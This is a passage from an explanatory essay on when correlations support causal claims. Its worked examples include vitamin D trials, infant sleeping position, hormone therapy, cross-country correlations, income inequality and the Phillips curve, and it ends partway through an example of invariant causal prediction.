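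Many trials enrolled people who already had enough vitamin D, which could hide a real benefit. If a fifth of participants are deficient, supplements multiply their risk of death by 0.69, and the pills have no effect on anyone else, then the trial's overall risk ratio would be 0.94 (0.2 × 0.69 + 0.8 × 1), assuming everyone starts with the same risk.

*Meta-Analysis of Long-Term Vitamin D Supplementation on Overall Mortality* reports a mortality ratio of 0.94 (interval 0.90 to 0.98) for 13 trials that lasted three years or more, compared with 1.04 for 29 shorter trials. The match with the invented example is a coincidence, but a small average benefit is compatible with a large one for a few people. Dalamaga and colleagues conclude that supplements mainly reduce mortality among deficient or older people, and they advise against giving them to everyone. Low vitamin D probably does harm some people,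 as the cohort studies suggested, but those studies were a poor guide to how much most people would benefit from supplements.

### Which questions get a trial

These comparisons cover only the questions that somebody decided to test. According to the NHS's *Vitamin D and multiple health outcomes*, researchers had linked vitamin D levels to 137 outcomes, but trials had covered only 10 of them. Observational studies and trials both suggested a benefit for just one outcome, birth weight. When Wang and colleagues searched for observational studies that emulated trials, they excluded 446 papers because nobody had run the trials being emulated, about nine for each of the 49 papers they could use.

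This selection could bias the record in either direction. Nobody will randomly assign people to smoke for decades, so the record leaves out one of the greatest successes of observational research. But researchers also rarely pay for trials of correlations that seem unlikely to be causal, and leaving those out makes observational research look more reliable.

The record also consists mostly of drug studies, which make up 99 of the 106 emulations. Wang and colleagues excluded lifestyle, education and policy interventions because they are hard to standardize and depend heavily on context. Their correlation of 0.58 is therefore a poor guide to whether, for example, a teaching method that is correlated with good grades in one country would improve grades in another.

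Trials are also an imperfect standard, and even those with nearly identical designs sometimes disagree. Köppe and colleagues point out that trials often exclude older patients and those with several illnesses. Participants may also take their drugs more reliably than ordinary patients do. In two emulations using records from American military veterans, 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial. So when a trial contradicts an observational study, the observational study may still be right about the patients it covered.

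### A threshold for acting

People often have to decide what to do before any trial exists. How sure they need to be depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Let p be the probability that the relation is causal, B the net benefit of acting if it is, and C the net loss from acting if it is not. The expected gain from acting is p × B − (1 − p) × C, which is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed this rule in 1975 for doctors who have to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis.

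Suppose a daily pill would prevent 60 deaths a year per 100,000 people if a correlation is causal, and would cause 10 deaths from bleeding whether or not it is. Then B is 50, C is 10 and the threshold is 10/60, or 17%. If the probability that the correlation is causal is 30%, giving everyone the pill prevents a net 8 deaths a year on average (0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 10). If the probability is 10%, it causes a net 4 deaths a year on average.

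Benefits usually turn out smaller in trials than in observational studies, and the estimate of B should allow for this. If confounding accounts for half of the apparent benefit, the pill prevents only 30 deaths, B falls to 20, and the threshold doubles to 33%. The probability also has to be the probability that the planned action works, because low vitamin D might shorten lives even if a particular supplement doesn't lengthen them.

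The rule compares acting now with never acting, but we can often wait for a trial. Suppose a trial would settle the question in three years, and we count the lives saved over the next ten. With a probability of 30%, giving everyone the pill at once and never checking saves 80 lives on average. Waiting for the trial, and then giving the pill only if it works, saves 105 (7 × 0.3 × 50). So waiting can be better even when the probability is well above the threshold. Giving the pill during the trial and stopping if it fails would save 129, but people may refuse to join a trial of something their doctors already recommend. With a probability of 80%, acting at once is better than waiting, because it saves 380 lives rather than 280.

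### Infant sleeping position

Until the mid-1950s, most books on infant care available in Britain advised parents to put babies to sleep on their back or side. Then many authors began to recommend the front. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care* and the front in the 1956 edition. He later explained the change by saying that a baby on its back is more likely to choke on vomit and may get a flattened head. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues reviewed 83 books and pamphlets in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) and found that authors kept recommending the front until 1988, based on untested theories.

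Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the sudden death of a baby for which doctors can find no explanation. By 1970, two studies had compared the sleeping positions of babies who died of it with those of healthy babies. Together they give an odds ratio of 2.93 for sleeping on the front rather than the back, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 7.47, but nobody combined them at the time. The researcher who published the second study doubted its result because it was significant for the babies' usual position but not for the position in which they died. No further study of the question appeared until 1986.

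The threshold for changing the advice was very low. Suppose that half of all babies sleep on their fronts and that 2 in 1,000 die of SIDS, which was the British rate in 1989 according to Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026). If front sleeping triples the risk, then 3 in 1,000 die among babies who sleep on their fronts and 1 in 1,000 among the rest, so moving 1,000 babies onto their backs prevents 2 deaths. Suppose also that Spock was right about choking, and that it kills 1 in 10,000 babies who sleep on their backs. Then B is 1.9 deaths per 1,000, C is 0.1, and the threshold is 5%. Two studies with similar results, even imperfect ones, put the probability well above that.

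Even this threshold is probably too high. A study of 111 newborns found that those on their backs still spat up milk but had no serious breathing trouble as a result. Back sleeping makes a flattened head about twice as likely, but this is usually harmless and fades with age. Recommending front sleeping was also an intervention, and the evidence for it was worse, so it should not have been treated as a neutral default that only strong evidence could overturn.

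Around 1990, campaigns began telling parents not to put babies to sleep on their front, and SIDS fell by 50 to 70% in many countries. Like the drop in deaths after Semmelweis introduced chlorine, a sudden fall after a change in practice is much stronger evidence than another comparison of the same kind. The size of the fall is also consistent with the odds ratios. If half of all babies had slept on their front and nearly all of them switched, an odds ratio of 2.95 would predict a fall of about 49%, and one of 6.91 a fall of about 75%.

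Gilbert and colleagues found those odds ratios in studies from before and after the advice changed. They attribute the difference mainly to who followed the advice. While doctors recommended front sleeping, the families most likely to comply had babies at low risk for other reasons, which hid part of the harm. Once doctors advised against it, the families who still did it were at higher risk anyway, which exaggerated the harm. Gilbert and colleagues call this the *healthy adopter* effect. Parents whose babies had died may also have been reluctant to report a position they now knew to be dangerous.

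The delay led to many deaths. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that England and Wales had about 11,000 more deaths from 1974 to 1991 than they would have had at the rate seen just after the national campaign, or nearly 12 a week. The estimate is crude because it counts the whole fall in the death rate as an effect of the campaign. Gilbert and colleagues found no randomized trial of sleeping position. A trial in 1970 would have needed roughly 16,000 babies to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3 and 1 deaths per 1,000.

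### Hormone replacement and heart disease

The healthy adopter effect can also make a useless treatment look protective. Many women take oestrogen, often with a second hormone called a progestin, to relieve hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. In observational studies, these women had much less heart disease. The Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses for decades, reported in 2000 that current users had 0.61 times the risk of a major coronary event (confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71). Oestrogen also improves cholesterol levels, which was a plausible mechanism. Many doctors therefore prescribed hormones to prevent heart disease.

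Trials contradicted the correlation between hormone therapy and lower rates of heart disease. In the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study, 2,763 women who already had heart disease took hormones or a placebo. The results, published in 1998, showed 172 heart attacks and coronary deaths with hormones and 176 with the placebo. The Women's Health Initiative then tested oestrogen with a progestin in 16,608 mostly healthy women, and the investigators stopped the trial ahead of schedule in 2002. Women on hormones had 1.29 times the risk of coronary heart disease of women on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63). In a separate trial of oestrogen alone, in women without a uterus, the risk was 0.91 times that on the placebo (0.75 to 1.12).

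The table shows how the combined hormones changed the number of women affected in the 2002 results.

| Outcome | Change per 10,000 women a year |
|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | +7 |
| Stroke | +8 |
| Blood clot in the lung | +8 |
| Breast cancer | +8 |
| Colorectal cancer | −6 |
| Hip fracture | −5 |

In the placebo group, about 30 women per 10,000 developed coronary heart disease each year. If the nurses' ratio of 0.61 had been causal, hormones would have prevented about 12 of these cases. The other effects in the table add up to 13 extra cases of disease or injury. Counting every case equally, which is crude, C is 13 and B is −1. So hormones would not have been worth taking to prevent disease even if the correlation had been entirely causal. (Relief from symptoms is a separate benefit.)

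Doctors in the 1990s did not have these figures. Someone who knew about every effect except stroke would have put C at 5 and B at 7, for a threshold of 42%. Dozens of observational studies seemed to meet that threshold easily. The rule is unreliable if the estimate of harm is wrong, and the harms of a drug that healthy people take for years are hard to estimate without a trial. Recommending back sleeping was less risky because it had been the usual advice before, and the feared harms were few and easy to check.

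Women who took hormones were on average wealthier and healthier than those who did not, but the observational studies also had a problem with timing. In the Women's Health Initiative trial, the extra heart disease was greatest in the first year of treatment. Comparing current users with women who never took hormones can miss much of this harm, because women who fall ill or stop soon after starting may no longer count as current users. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as if the women had entered a trial, comparing those who started hormones with those who did not. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 in the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up, and both confidence intervals included 1. The reanalysis removed the apparent protection without new data, although Hernán's team already knew the trial's results.

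## What do correlations between countries show?

Countries whose people eat more chocolate tend to win more Nobel prizes per person. *Chocolate consumption, cognitive function, and Nobel laureates* (Messerli, 2012) compared chocolate consumption per person in 23 countries with the number of laureates per 10 million inhabitants. The blog of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the article, gives the correlation as 0.791, with a p-value below 0.0001 (NEJM, 2012). According to CBS News' *Eating chocolate may help you win Nobel Prize*, Switzerland ranked highest on both measures, and China, Japan and Brazil ranked lowest. Sweden had 32 laureates, although its chocolate consumption predicted only 14, and the correlation was stronger without Sweden.

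Messerli suggested that flavanols, compounds in cocoa, improve thinking. The article was at least partly a joke, and medical librarians indexed it under "Wit and Humor as Topic". But the correlation is real, and much larger than most correlations that psychologists interpret seriously.

Wealth is an obvious common cause, since rich countries can afford both chocolate and laboratories. The prizes also go back to 1901, so many of the laureates died long before the years covered by Messerli's chocolate figures. The p-value accounts for neither problem. It only measures how often 23 unrelated countries would produce such a strong correlation by chance, and even for that purpose it is too low, because the test treats Denmark, Norway and Sweden as unrelated.

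### Galton's problem

In the 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across several hundred societies, and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had developed their customs separately. If ten of them had copied a custom from one source, they were closer to one case than to ten. Social scientists call this *Galton's problem*. The broader term is *non-independence*, which means that cases resemble one another through proximity or common descent, so they carry less information than the same number of independent cases would.

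*Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) gives examples of both kinds of resemblance. Zambia and Tanzania are neighbours with similarly rugged land and similar levels of economic development. Tonga and Tuvalu are more than 1,500 km apart, but their languages and customs are similar because both inherited them from one Polynesian population more than 1,000 years ago.

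A simple model shows how much information this can cost. Suppose that n countries fall into regions of k countries each. Let a be the share of the variation in one quantity that comes from differences between regions, and b the same share for the other quantity. If the two quantities are unrelated, the correlation between them varies by chance about as much as it would among

n / (1 + (k − 1) × a × b)

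independent countries. With 240 countries in 12 regions of 20, and a and b both 0.8, that comes to about 18. A test that assumes 240 independent countries counts any correlation beyond about 0.13 as significant. With the information of only 18, chance produces a correlation that large about 60% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The formula also shows that clustering reduces the number of independent countries only if both quantities cluster. If b is zero, that number is still 240, however strongly the other quantity clusters by region. Adding countries to the same 12 regions hardly helps, because the number of independent countries never exceeds 19, just as repeating one study design never removes a shared bias. Messerli's correlation would stop being significant if the 23 countries carried only as much information as six independent ones.

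### How often researchers allow for it

Claessens and colleagues first measured how strongly countries cluster on eight variables, including income per person, income inequality and individualism. They used the distance between capitals for proximity and the family tree of the world's languages for shared ancestry. Proximity and ancestry often explained more than half of the differences between countries.

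They then reviewed the 100 most cited comparisons of countries on economic development or cultural values, 50 on each. 42% of the articles on development and 8% of those on values contained at least one analysis that tried to control for non-independence. Many of these articles tried only once or twice. They estimated that, among all 4,308 analyses, about 5% of those on development and 1% of those on values included such a control. Newer articles were no more likely to include one than older articles. Articles on values were less likely to include one if they appeared in more prestigious journals.

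Claessens and colleagues tested whether the usual controls work by simulating data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other. When location explained 80% of the variation in both variables, an ordinary regression produced a significant relation in 77% of the simulated datasets. When ancestry explained 80%, the rate was 36%. The table gives the false positive rates under these strong forms of dependence. Each rate comes from 100 datasets, so it could be off by several percentage points.

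| Control | Dependence on location | Dependence on ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 36% |
| Latitude or longitude | over 50% | little change |
| Language family | over 50% | 32% |
| Continent | 35% | little change |
| Average of the supposed cause within 2,000 km | 6% | little change |
| Model of all distances between nations | 23% | still too high |
| Model of the whole language tree | still too high | none above chance |

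Controlling for continent does not solve the problem because countries also cluster within continents. Portugal, for example, resembles Spain more than it resembles Finland. The 2,000 km average removes nearly all the false positives that come from location, but it also removes much of the real signal and would often miss a true correlation of 0.3. In the last two methods, the expected resemblance between countries rises with their closeness on the map or in the language tree. These methods therefore give little weight to a resemblance between close relatives, but they usually still detect true correlations of at least moderate size. The language-tree model's perfect score somewhat overstates how well it would do on real data, because the simulated data followed the same kind of tree, while real cultures also borrow from neighbours, trade and convert to one another's religions.

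Finally, the team reanalysed 12 published correlations with the last two methods. They chose correlations that had been significant and that they could reproduce from available data, and registered the list before applying any controls. Most of the correlations shrank, some by as much as half. The 95% interval then included zero for six of the 12, four about economic development and two about values.

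Half is a worrying proportion, but it does not mean that half of such correlations are false, because an interval that includes zero usually includes sizeable effects too. Claessens and colleagues also mostly reanalysed the simplest version of each result, without the other variables that the original researchers later added. They say they cannot reject the original claims.

### Modern outcomes and distant history

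Economists have found strong correlations between modern conditions and events centuries earlier. African countries that lost more people to the slave trade are poorer today, and German towns that had pogroms in the Middle Ages were more hostile to Jews under the Nazis. These studies often report *t-statistics* of four or five. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is above about two. A researcher can push a weak result past two by trying different variables or periods, but would struggle to push it to five. Large t-statistics therefore seemed to be evidence against cherry-picking.

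Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show that clustering alone can produce such numbers. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" one. Nearby towns had similar values, but the two sets of values were unrelated. The t-statistic was above 2 in 38% of the simulations and above 4 in 8%. Yule's nonsense correlations arise in the same way, except that the similar values are close together in time rather than in space.

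Conley and Kelly then took one leading result from each of 30 studies in prominent journals. Most of the original p-values were around 0.001 or lower. In 11 of the studies, the result stopped being significant when they added simple controls for broad regional trends, such as the gap between northern and southern Italy. After they also corrected the standard errors for clustering, only two of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level and two more at the 10% level. In two thirds of the studies, at least one large area gave an estimate with the opposite sign to the overall result.

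They stress that this does not refute any of the 30 studies. History may matter as much as the original researchers believed, but the data contain too few independent cases to show it.

### Should researchers always control for it?

Akaliyski and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Independence of Nations*, argue against controlling for non-independence every time, even though ignoring it is risky. They separate three problems that people tend to treat as one. Countries may share a common cause that has nothing to do with copying or descent. They may share traits through borrowing or ancestry, which is Galton's problem. Or their resemblance may make the estimate less precise without biasing it. A control that suits one of these problems can be wrong for another. In simulations, they found that a default control can remove bias, improve precision, have no effect, reduce precision or introduce a new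 bias.

For example, suppose that colonial powers spread both their languages and their legal systems, and that a country's legal system affects its income. Most of the variation in legal systems then lies between language families, and a researcher who controls for language removes that variation. The remaining variation, within each family, may have unusual origins, such as a revolution that changed the law and also wrecked the economy. The researcher would then be relying on misleading differences after discarding the informative ones.

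Akaliyski made a similar case in an earlier commentary on the 2023 paper. Claessens and colleagues answered in *Reply to: Controlling for non-independence of nations* that the commentary misread their argument in places and overstated the dangers. In *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, they add that the usual controls, such as latitude and continent, fail in plausible simulations whether or not anyone has a better method.

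The two sides agree on the main point, that the control should match the process that made the countries alike. They disagree about what to do by default, which matters most when nobody knows the process. Someone who has found a correlation with an unknown mechanism is usually in that position and cannot draw the causal model that Akaliyski and colleagues ask for. Ignoring the similarity between countries also assumes a causal model, and seldom a plausible one. The best option is probably to try several controls, each suited to a plausible process, and to treat a correlation that holds under only some of them as unsettled.

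### From countries to people

A correlation between countries may not hold among the people who live in them, even if it remains after every control. Messerli had no data on whether the laureates ate chocolate.

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gave the classic demonstration, using the 1930 US census. Immigrants were slightly more likely than people born in the United States to be illiterate, with a correlation of 0.12. But states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53, because immigrants had mostly settled in states where the existing residents could read. Anyone with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than other Americans. Inferring something about individuals from a correlation between groups is called the *ecological fallacy*.

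Group correlations also tend to be stronger than individual ones. Robinson found a correlation of 0.77 between the share of a state's population that was black and the share that was illiterate, but among individuals the correlation between being black and being illiterate was only 0.20. Most differences between people have nothing to do with where they live, and averaging cancels these out. *Bats, bugs, and babies* gives an extreme example with 16 invented people in four groups. Two variables have a correlation of −0.07 across the 16 people but 0.998 across the group averages.

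Averaging also makes Meehl's crud factor worse. *Updated IQ and Well-Being Scores for the 50 U.S. States* reports that it is hard to find two characteristics of American states that are *not* correlated. Average well-being correlates at −0.50 with temperature and −0.74 with religiosity, and average IQ correlates at 0.87 with credit scores. A correlation of 0.5 may be ordinary between two averages, though it would be impressive between two traits of individuals.

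*The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* warns that it would also be a mistake to trust only data on individuals. Some possible causes, such as income inequality, are properties of a whole society rather than of any one person. To test whether inequality harms people, researchers need to measure inequality for each place and health or happiness for each person, then compare people with similar incomes in different places. They call this a *multilevel* study.

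### Income inequality and well-being

In *The Spirit Level* (2009), the British epidemiologists Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett argued that unequal societies make people ill and unhappy. They compared 23 rich countries on 11 measures, including life expectancy, mental illness, trust, obesity and homicide (full list in Deeming 2013). They think inequality itself harms people, even the well-off. According to AMCIS's *A Revised Framework on the Psychology of Economic Inequality* (2026), the usual explanation is that inequality makes people more conscious of status, so they compare themselves with others and compete more, which harms their health and relationships.

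Their case for causation is much like Hill's. They argue that inequality comes before the harm, that stress is a biologically plausible route, and that no other explanation accounts for the pattern. They put particular weight on consistency. In a letter that Tax Research UK reproduces, they say researchers have found over 100 times that health is worse in more unequal societies, and they point to the same pattern among Russian regions and Chinese provinces. They attribute most negative findings to studies that measured inequality over too small an area, followed people too briefly, or adjusted for the very factors through which inequality acts. Equality Trust, a British campaign group, concedes that the evidence on what links inequality and health is inconclusive. Dorling (2015), in *The mother of underlying causes*, compares the situation to the early evidence on smoking and lung cancer.

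The comparison with smoking is weak because the correlation with inequality is much smaller. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which people in more unequal populations had 1.19 times the risk of depression. The E-value for that ratio is 1.67, compared with about 21 for cigarettes and lung cancer in the American cohort. Galton's problem also applies, because income inequality was one of the measures that Claessens and colleagues found to cluster strongly by both location and ancestry. Among rich countries, the Nordic ones tend to be more equal than the English-speaking ones, but the two groups also differ in many other ways.

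Nettle (2018), in *Why inequality is bad*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve status anxiety. Suppose that a person's health depends only on their own income and improves by the same amount each time that income doubles. In one country everyone earns $50,000, while in another half the people earn $20,000 and half earn $80,000. Average income is the same, but average health in the second country is only what it would be if everyone there earned $40,000, because the poor half loses more health than the rich half gains. The correlation between inequality and poor health would then be real, and moving money from rich to poor would improve average health, even though nobody would be ill because their neighbours were richer.

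A multilevel study can separate these explanations because it can compare people with the same income. In November 2025 the social psychologist Nicolas Sommet and four colleagues published a meta-analysis of such studies in *Nature*. According to LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026), Sommet read *The Spirit Level* in 2014 and was "totally convinced" until the data turned out weaker than the book had suggested. *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness* (Sommet and Elliot, 2022) had already found effects equivalent to zero.

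The new analysis covered 168 studies with over 11 million participants in 38,335 places. Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health* quotes the main results, which use the Gini coefficient, a measure that is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. For each rise of 0.05, the odds of reporting higher well-being were 0.979 times as high (confidence interval 0.951 to 1.008). The average effect is small even at 0.951, the worse end of that interval. At that rate, a difference of 0.10, slightly less than the gap between Sweden and the United States, would multiply the odds by 0.90. If 50% of people in the more equal country were satisfied with their lives, 47.5% of people in the less equal country would be.

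After the team applied a statistical correction for missing studies, the odds ratio relating inequality to mental health was 1.019 (0.990 to 1.049), which is compatible with no association. Without the correction, mental health seemed worse in more unequal places, but small, imprecise studies with large effects were over-represented, a sign that researchers had left unwelcome results unpublished. The team also asked other researchers for unpublished work. About 95% of 768 alternative analyses supported the overall conclusion.

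The association varied between samples. Greater inequality went with poorer mental health in samples with low incomes. It also went with lower well-being where inflation was high, and with *higher* well-being where inflation was low. The team had linked the studies to more than 500 World Bank indicators, and a search that wide will find some patterns by chance, but these patterns also appeared in a separate poll of up to two million people. Sommet has since proposed that comparing oneself with richer people can be discouraging but can also give people something to aim for. If so, the usual mechanism may be partly right and still produce no harm on average.

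These results cover life satisfaction, happiness and mental health, but not life expectancy, violence or trust, which *The Spirit Level* was also about. Stats and Society's *The inequality book that shaped a decade is coming apart* describes other reviews that found very small associations for some of those outcomes. The meta-analysis does answer one of Wilkinson and Pickett's objections. Conversable Economist (2026) reports that the result for well-being did not depend on geographic scale, so studying small areas does not explain why it was close to zero.

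The main criticism, which Stats and Society also makes, is that nearly all of the 168 studies are observational. Sommet's team rated 80% of them at high risk of bias. *Kako ekonomska neenakost vpliva na zadovoljstvo z življenjem?*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur, adds that more than 60% had missing or badly chosen control variables and that most measured people only once. A hidden common cause can conceal a real effect as well as create the appearance of one. If unequal cities also have better jobs and hospitals, for instance, those benefits could offset real harm from inequality. So the meta-analysis does not prove that inequality is harmless. But Wilkinson and Pickett relied heavily on how often the correlation had recurred, and that argument is now much weaker for well-being and mental health.

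Some newer evidence still points the other way. *The long reach of childhood income inequality*, a study of twins in several countries, found more depressive symptoms among adults who had grown up amid greater inequality. Scores were about 0.3 points higher for each additional 1% of inequality, on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation, and the association was stronger in poorer countries. But twins who grow up together experience the same national inequality, so comparing one twin with the other cannot rule out other differences between countries as the explanation.

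The disagreement affects only some policy choices. De Schutter and Pickett (2024) want governments to tackle mental illness by reducing inequality, with higher taxes on the wealthy to pay for social protection. Sommet would concentrate on lifting people out of poverty. Taxing the rich to support the poor reduces both inequality and poverty. The two views conflict over policies that reduce only one, such as a tax on the rich that doesn't help the poor, or growth policies that make the poor better off and the rich much richer.

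## Will the correlation hold under new conditions?

A government that reduced inequality to make people happier would be relying on a correlation observed before its policy changed the conditions. Mill would trust an unexplained regularity only near the time and place where it was observed. Some have held far beyond that range, while others have failed almost immediately.

### Two formulas without an explanation

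In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Titius published a rule for the planets' distances from the sun, which Johann Bode later made famous. Taking the earth's distance as 1, the rule is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury is an exception and gets only the 0.4. No known planet fitted n = 3.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
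| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | 3% |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | 5% |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1% |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 | 4% |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 | 2% |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 | 29% |

Uranus and the asteroid Ceres turned up almost exactly where the rule put them, but Neptune did not.

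In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the light that glowing hydrogen gives off. The light contains only certain wavelengths, or lines, and four of them are visible. Balmer's formula, in nanometres, is

wavelength = 364.56 × n² / (n² − 4)

For n = 3, 4, 5 and 6, Balmer's formula gives wavelengths of 656.2, 486.1, 434.0 and 410.1 nanometres, which matched the best measurements to about one part in 40,000. Balmer had no idea why the formula worked, but it later fitted many more lines in the ultraviolet, and a generalized version fitted new series of lines. In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr explained it with a model in which an atom's electron can have only certain energies and gives off light when it drops from one to another.

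Even without Bohr's model, there were reasons to trust Balmer's formula more than Titius's rule. Titius chose three numbers, made an exception for Mercury and left one place empty to fit the distances of six planets, so at most three of those distances tested his rule. Balmer chose one number to fit four lines, although he also had to search for the form of the formula.

Balmer's formula was also far more precise. Neighbouring planets differ in distance by a factor of about 1.9 on average, so a random guess would come within 5% of a planet's distance about one time in six. The hydrogen lines are about 80 nanometres apart, so a random guess would match the accuracy of Balmer's formula only about one time in 3,000.

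Success on new cases is usually a good test of a rule, but its strength depends on how easily the rule could have succeeded by luck. The planetary rule succeeded twice. If each success had a one in six chance of happening by luck, the two together would raise the probability that the rule was a real law from 1% to only 27%. A single new line that matched Balmer's formula as closely as the first four would raise the probability that the formula was a real law from 1% to 97%.

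Hydrogen gave the same lines in laboratories and in stars, so their pattern could hardly depend on the history of one sample of gas. This was another clue that the hydrogen formula was more likely to hold than the planetary one. Only one planetary system was known, and the distances in it could easily have depended on how it happened to form.

Physicists did not know exactly where Balmer's formula applied until Bohr explained it. In 1896 the American astronomer Edward Pickering found lines in a star's light that fitted the formula only if n, normally a whole number, could also take values such as 3½. Astronomers took them for hydrogen lines. Bohr's model implied, correctly, that they came from helium atoms that had lost an electron.

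### When acting on a regularity destroys it

An economic regularity is less secure than one about planets or atoms, because it depends on people's expectations, which may change when a government tries to exploit the regularity. Planets and atoms don't change their behaviour when people use a formula about them.

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared unemployment with wage growth in Britain from 1861 to 1913. King (2008), in *The Phillips Curve and U.S. Macroeconomic Policy*, gives the curve that Phillips fitted, with both quantities in per cent:

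wage growth = −0.9 + 9.638 × unemployment^(−1.394)

On Phillips's curve, wages rise by 0.1% a year at 5% unemployment and by 2.8% at 2%. Phillips fitted the curve's three parameters to six points, each an average over a business cycle. But he found that British data from 1948 to 1957 were broadly consistent with the same curve, so it had some success on new cases.

Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow then drew a similar curve for American prices. Stable prices seemed to require unemployment of 5 to 6%, while 3% unemployment would come with inflation of 4 to 5% a year. They warned that these figures applied only to the next few years and that changing expectations might shift the curve. But by 1969, most prominent models of the American economy included a lasting trade-off.

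The trade-off between inflation and unemployment didn't last. Bryan's *The Great Inflation* reports that the United States had about 1% inflation and 5% unemployment in 1964. Ten years later, inflation was over 12% and unemployment was above 7%. By the summer of 1980, inflation was near 14.5% and unemployment was over 7.5%.

Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted in the late 1960s that the curve would shift. Workers and firms care about what wages will buy, so they add the inflation they expect to the wages and prices they set. In a simple version, with all figures in per cent,

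inflation = expected inflation + (5 − unemployment)

As long as people expect 1% inflation, 4% unemployment goes with 2% inflation. If a government keeps unemployment at 4% and people come to expect the previous year's inflation, inflation rises by a point every year and reaches 11% after ten years. The government may have thought it could have lower unemployment permanently for one extra point of inflation. King notes that Phillips's six points came from a time when Britain was on the gold standard, which limited how far prices could rise or fall. The curve could look stable in those data because people had little reason to expect lasting inflation.

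The breakdown is hard to attribute to a single cause because the price of oil quadrupled in the months after October 1973. But the correlation had begun to fail earlier. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that unemployment rose in 1970 as policymakers intended, but inflation went up from 4.8% to 5.3% instead of falling. A short-run trade-off between inflation and unemployment survived. When the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, forced inflation below 5% in the early 1980s, unemployment temporarily rose to nearly 11%.

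In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas generalized the objection, which economists now call the *Lucas critique*. People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a relation estimated under one policy may change under another. Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing* that a model can therefore make good short-term forecasts and still fail to predict what a new policy will do.

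A related idea is *Goodhart's law*, which comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when the authorities use it for control. For example, test scores may be a good guide to what pupils know until a government pays schools for high scores and teachers start drilling pupils on the test.

An intervention can also change a system in ways unrelated to expectations or targets. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, retells the case of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours, and the village's customs of mutual support broke down. A correct account of the village before the project would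 not have been enough to predict this, because the project changed how the village worked.

A good fit to past data can't settle whether a correlation will hold under new conditions. *Low Inflation Bends the Phillips Curve* (2019) compares two versions of the curve, one that is straight but has shifted downward and one that flattens when inflation is low. The two versions explain 60 years of inflation equally well. But with unemployment as low as it was in 2019, the straight version predicted little change in inflation, while the bent one predicted a rise.

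### Testing for invariance

The American philosopher James Woodward made this kind of stability central to causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He counts a relation between X and Y as causal if it is *invariant* under at least some interventions on X, meaning that it stays the same when someone changes X. The intervention must affect Y only through X and must be unrelated to Y's other causes.

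A barometer reading predicts storms in many places, but not if someone moves the needle by hand. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it, even when someone changes the weight, until the spring deforms. The relation between weight and stretch is therefore causal within a limited range, and people can discover this without knowing what happens inside the metal. The Phillips curve might likewise be causal for brief changes in demand but not for a permanent policy.

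Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned invariance into a method for finding causes. It needs data from at least two *environments*, such as different regions or the periods before and after a change. Researchers don't have to know exactly what differs between the environments. The method has three steps:

1. Take every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, and estimate how the outcome depends on it.
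2. Discard every set whose relation to the outcome differs between environments, either in the slopes or in the size of the leftover errors.
3. Report only the predictors that belong to all the remaining sets.

Suppose that rainfall affects the harvest and the harvest affects how much farmers spend. Measure all three as deviations from their averages, and let

harvest = rainfall + noise

spending = harvest + noise

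where each noise term is independent and has a variance of 1. Rainfall has a variance of 1 in the first region and 4 in the second. With unlimited data, a researcher who doesn't know these equations would find the following relations when predicting the harvest:

| Predictors | First region | Second region | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | leftover variance 2 | leftover variance 5 | No |
| Rainfall | slope 1, leftover variance 1 | slope 1, leftover variance 1 | Yes |
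| Spending | slope 0.67, leftover variance 0.67 | slope 0.83, leftover variance 0.83 | No |
| Both | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, leftover variance 0.5 | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, leftover variance 0.5 | Yes |

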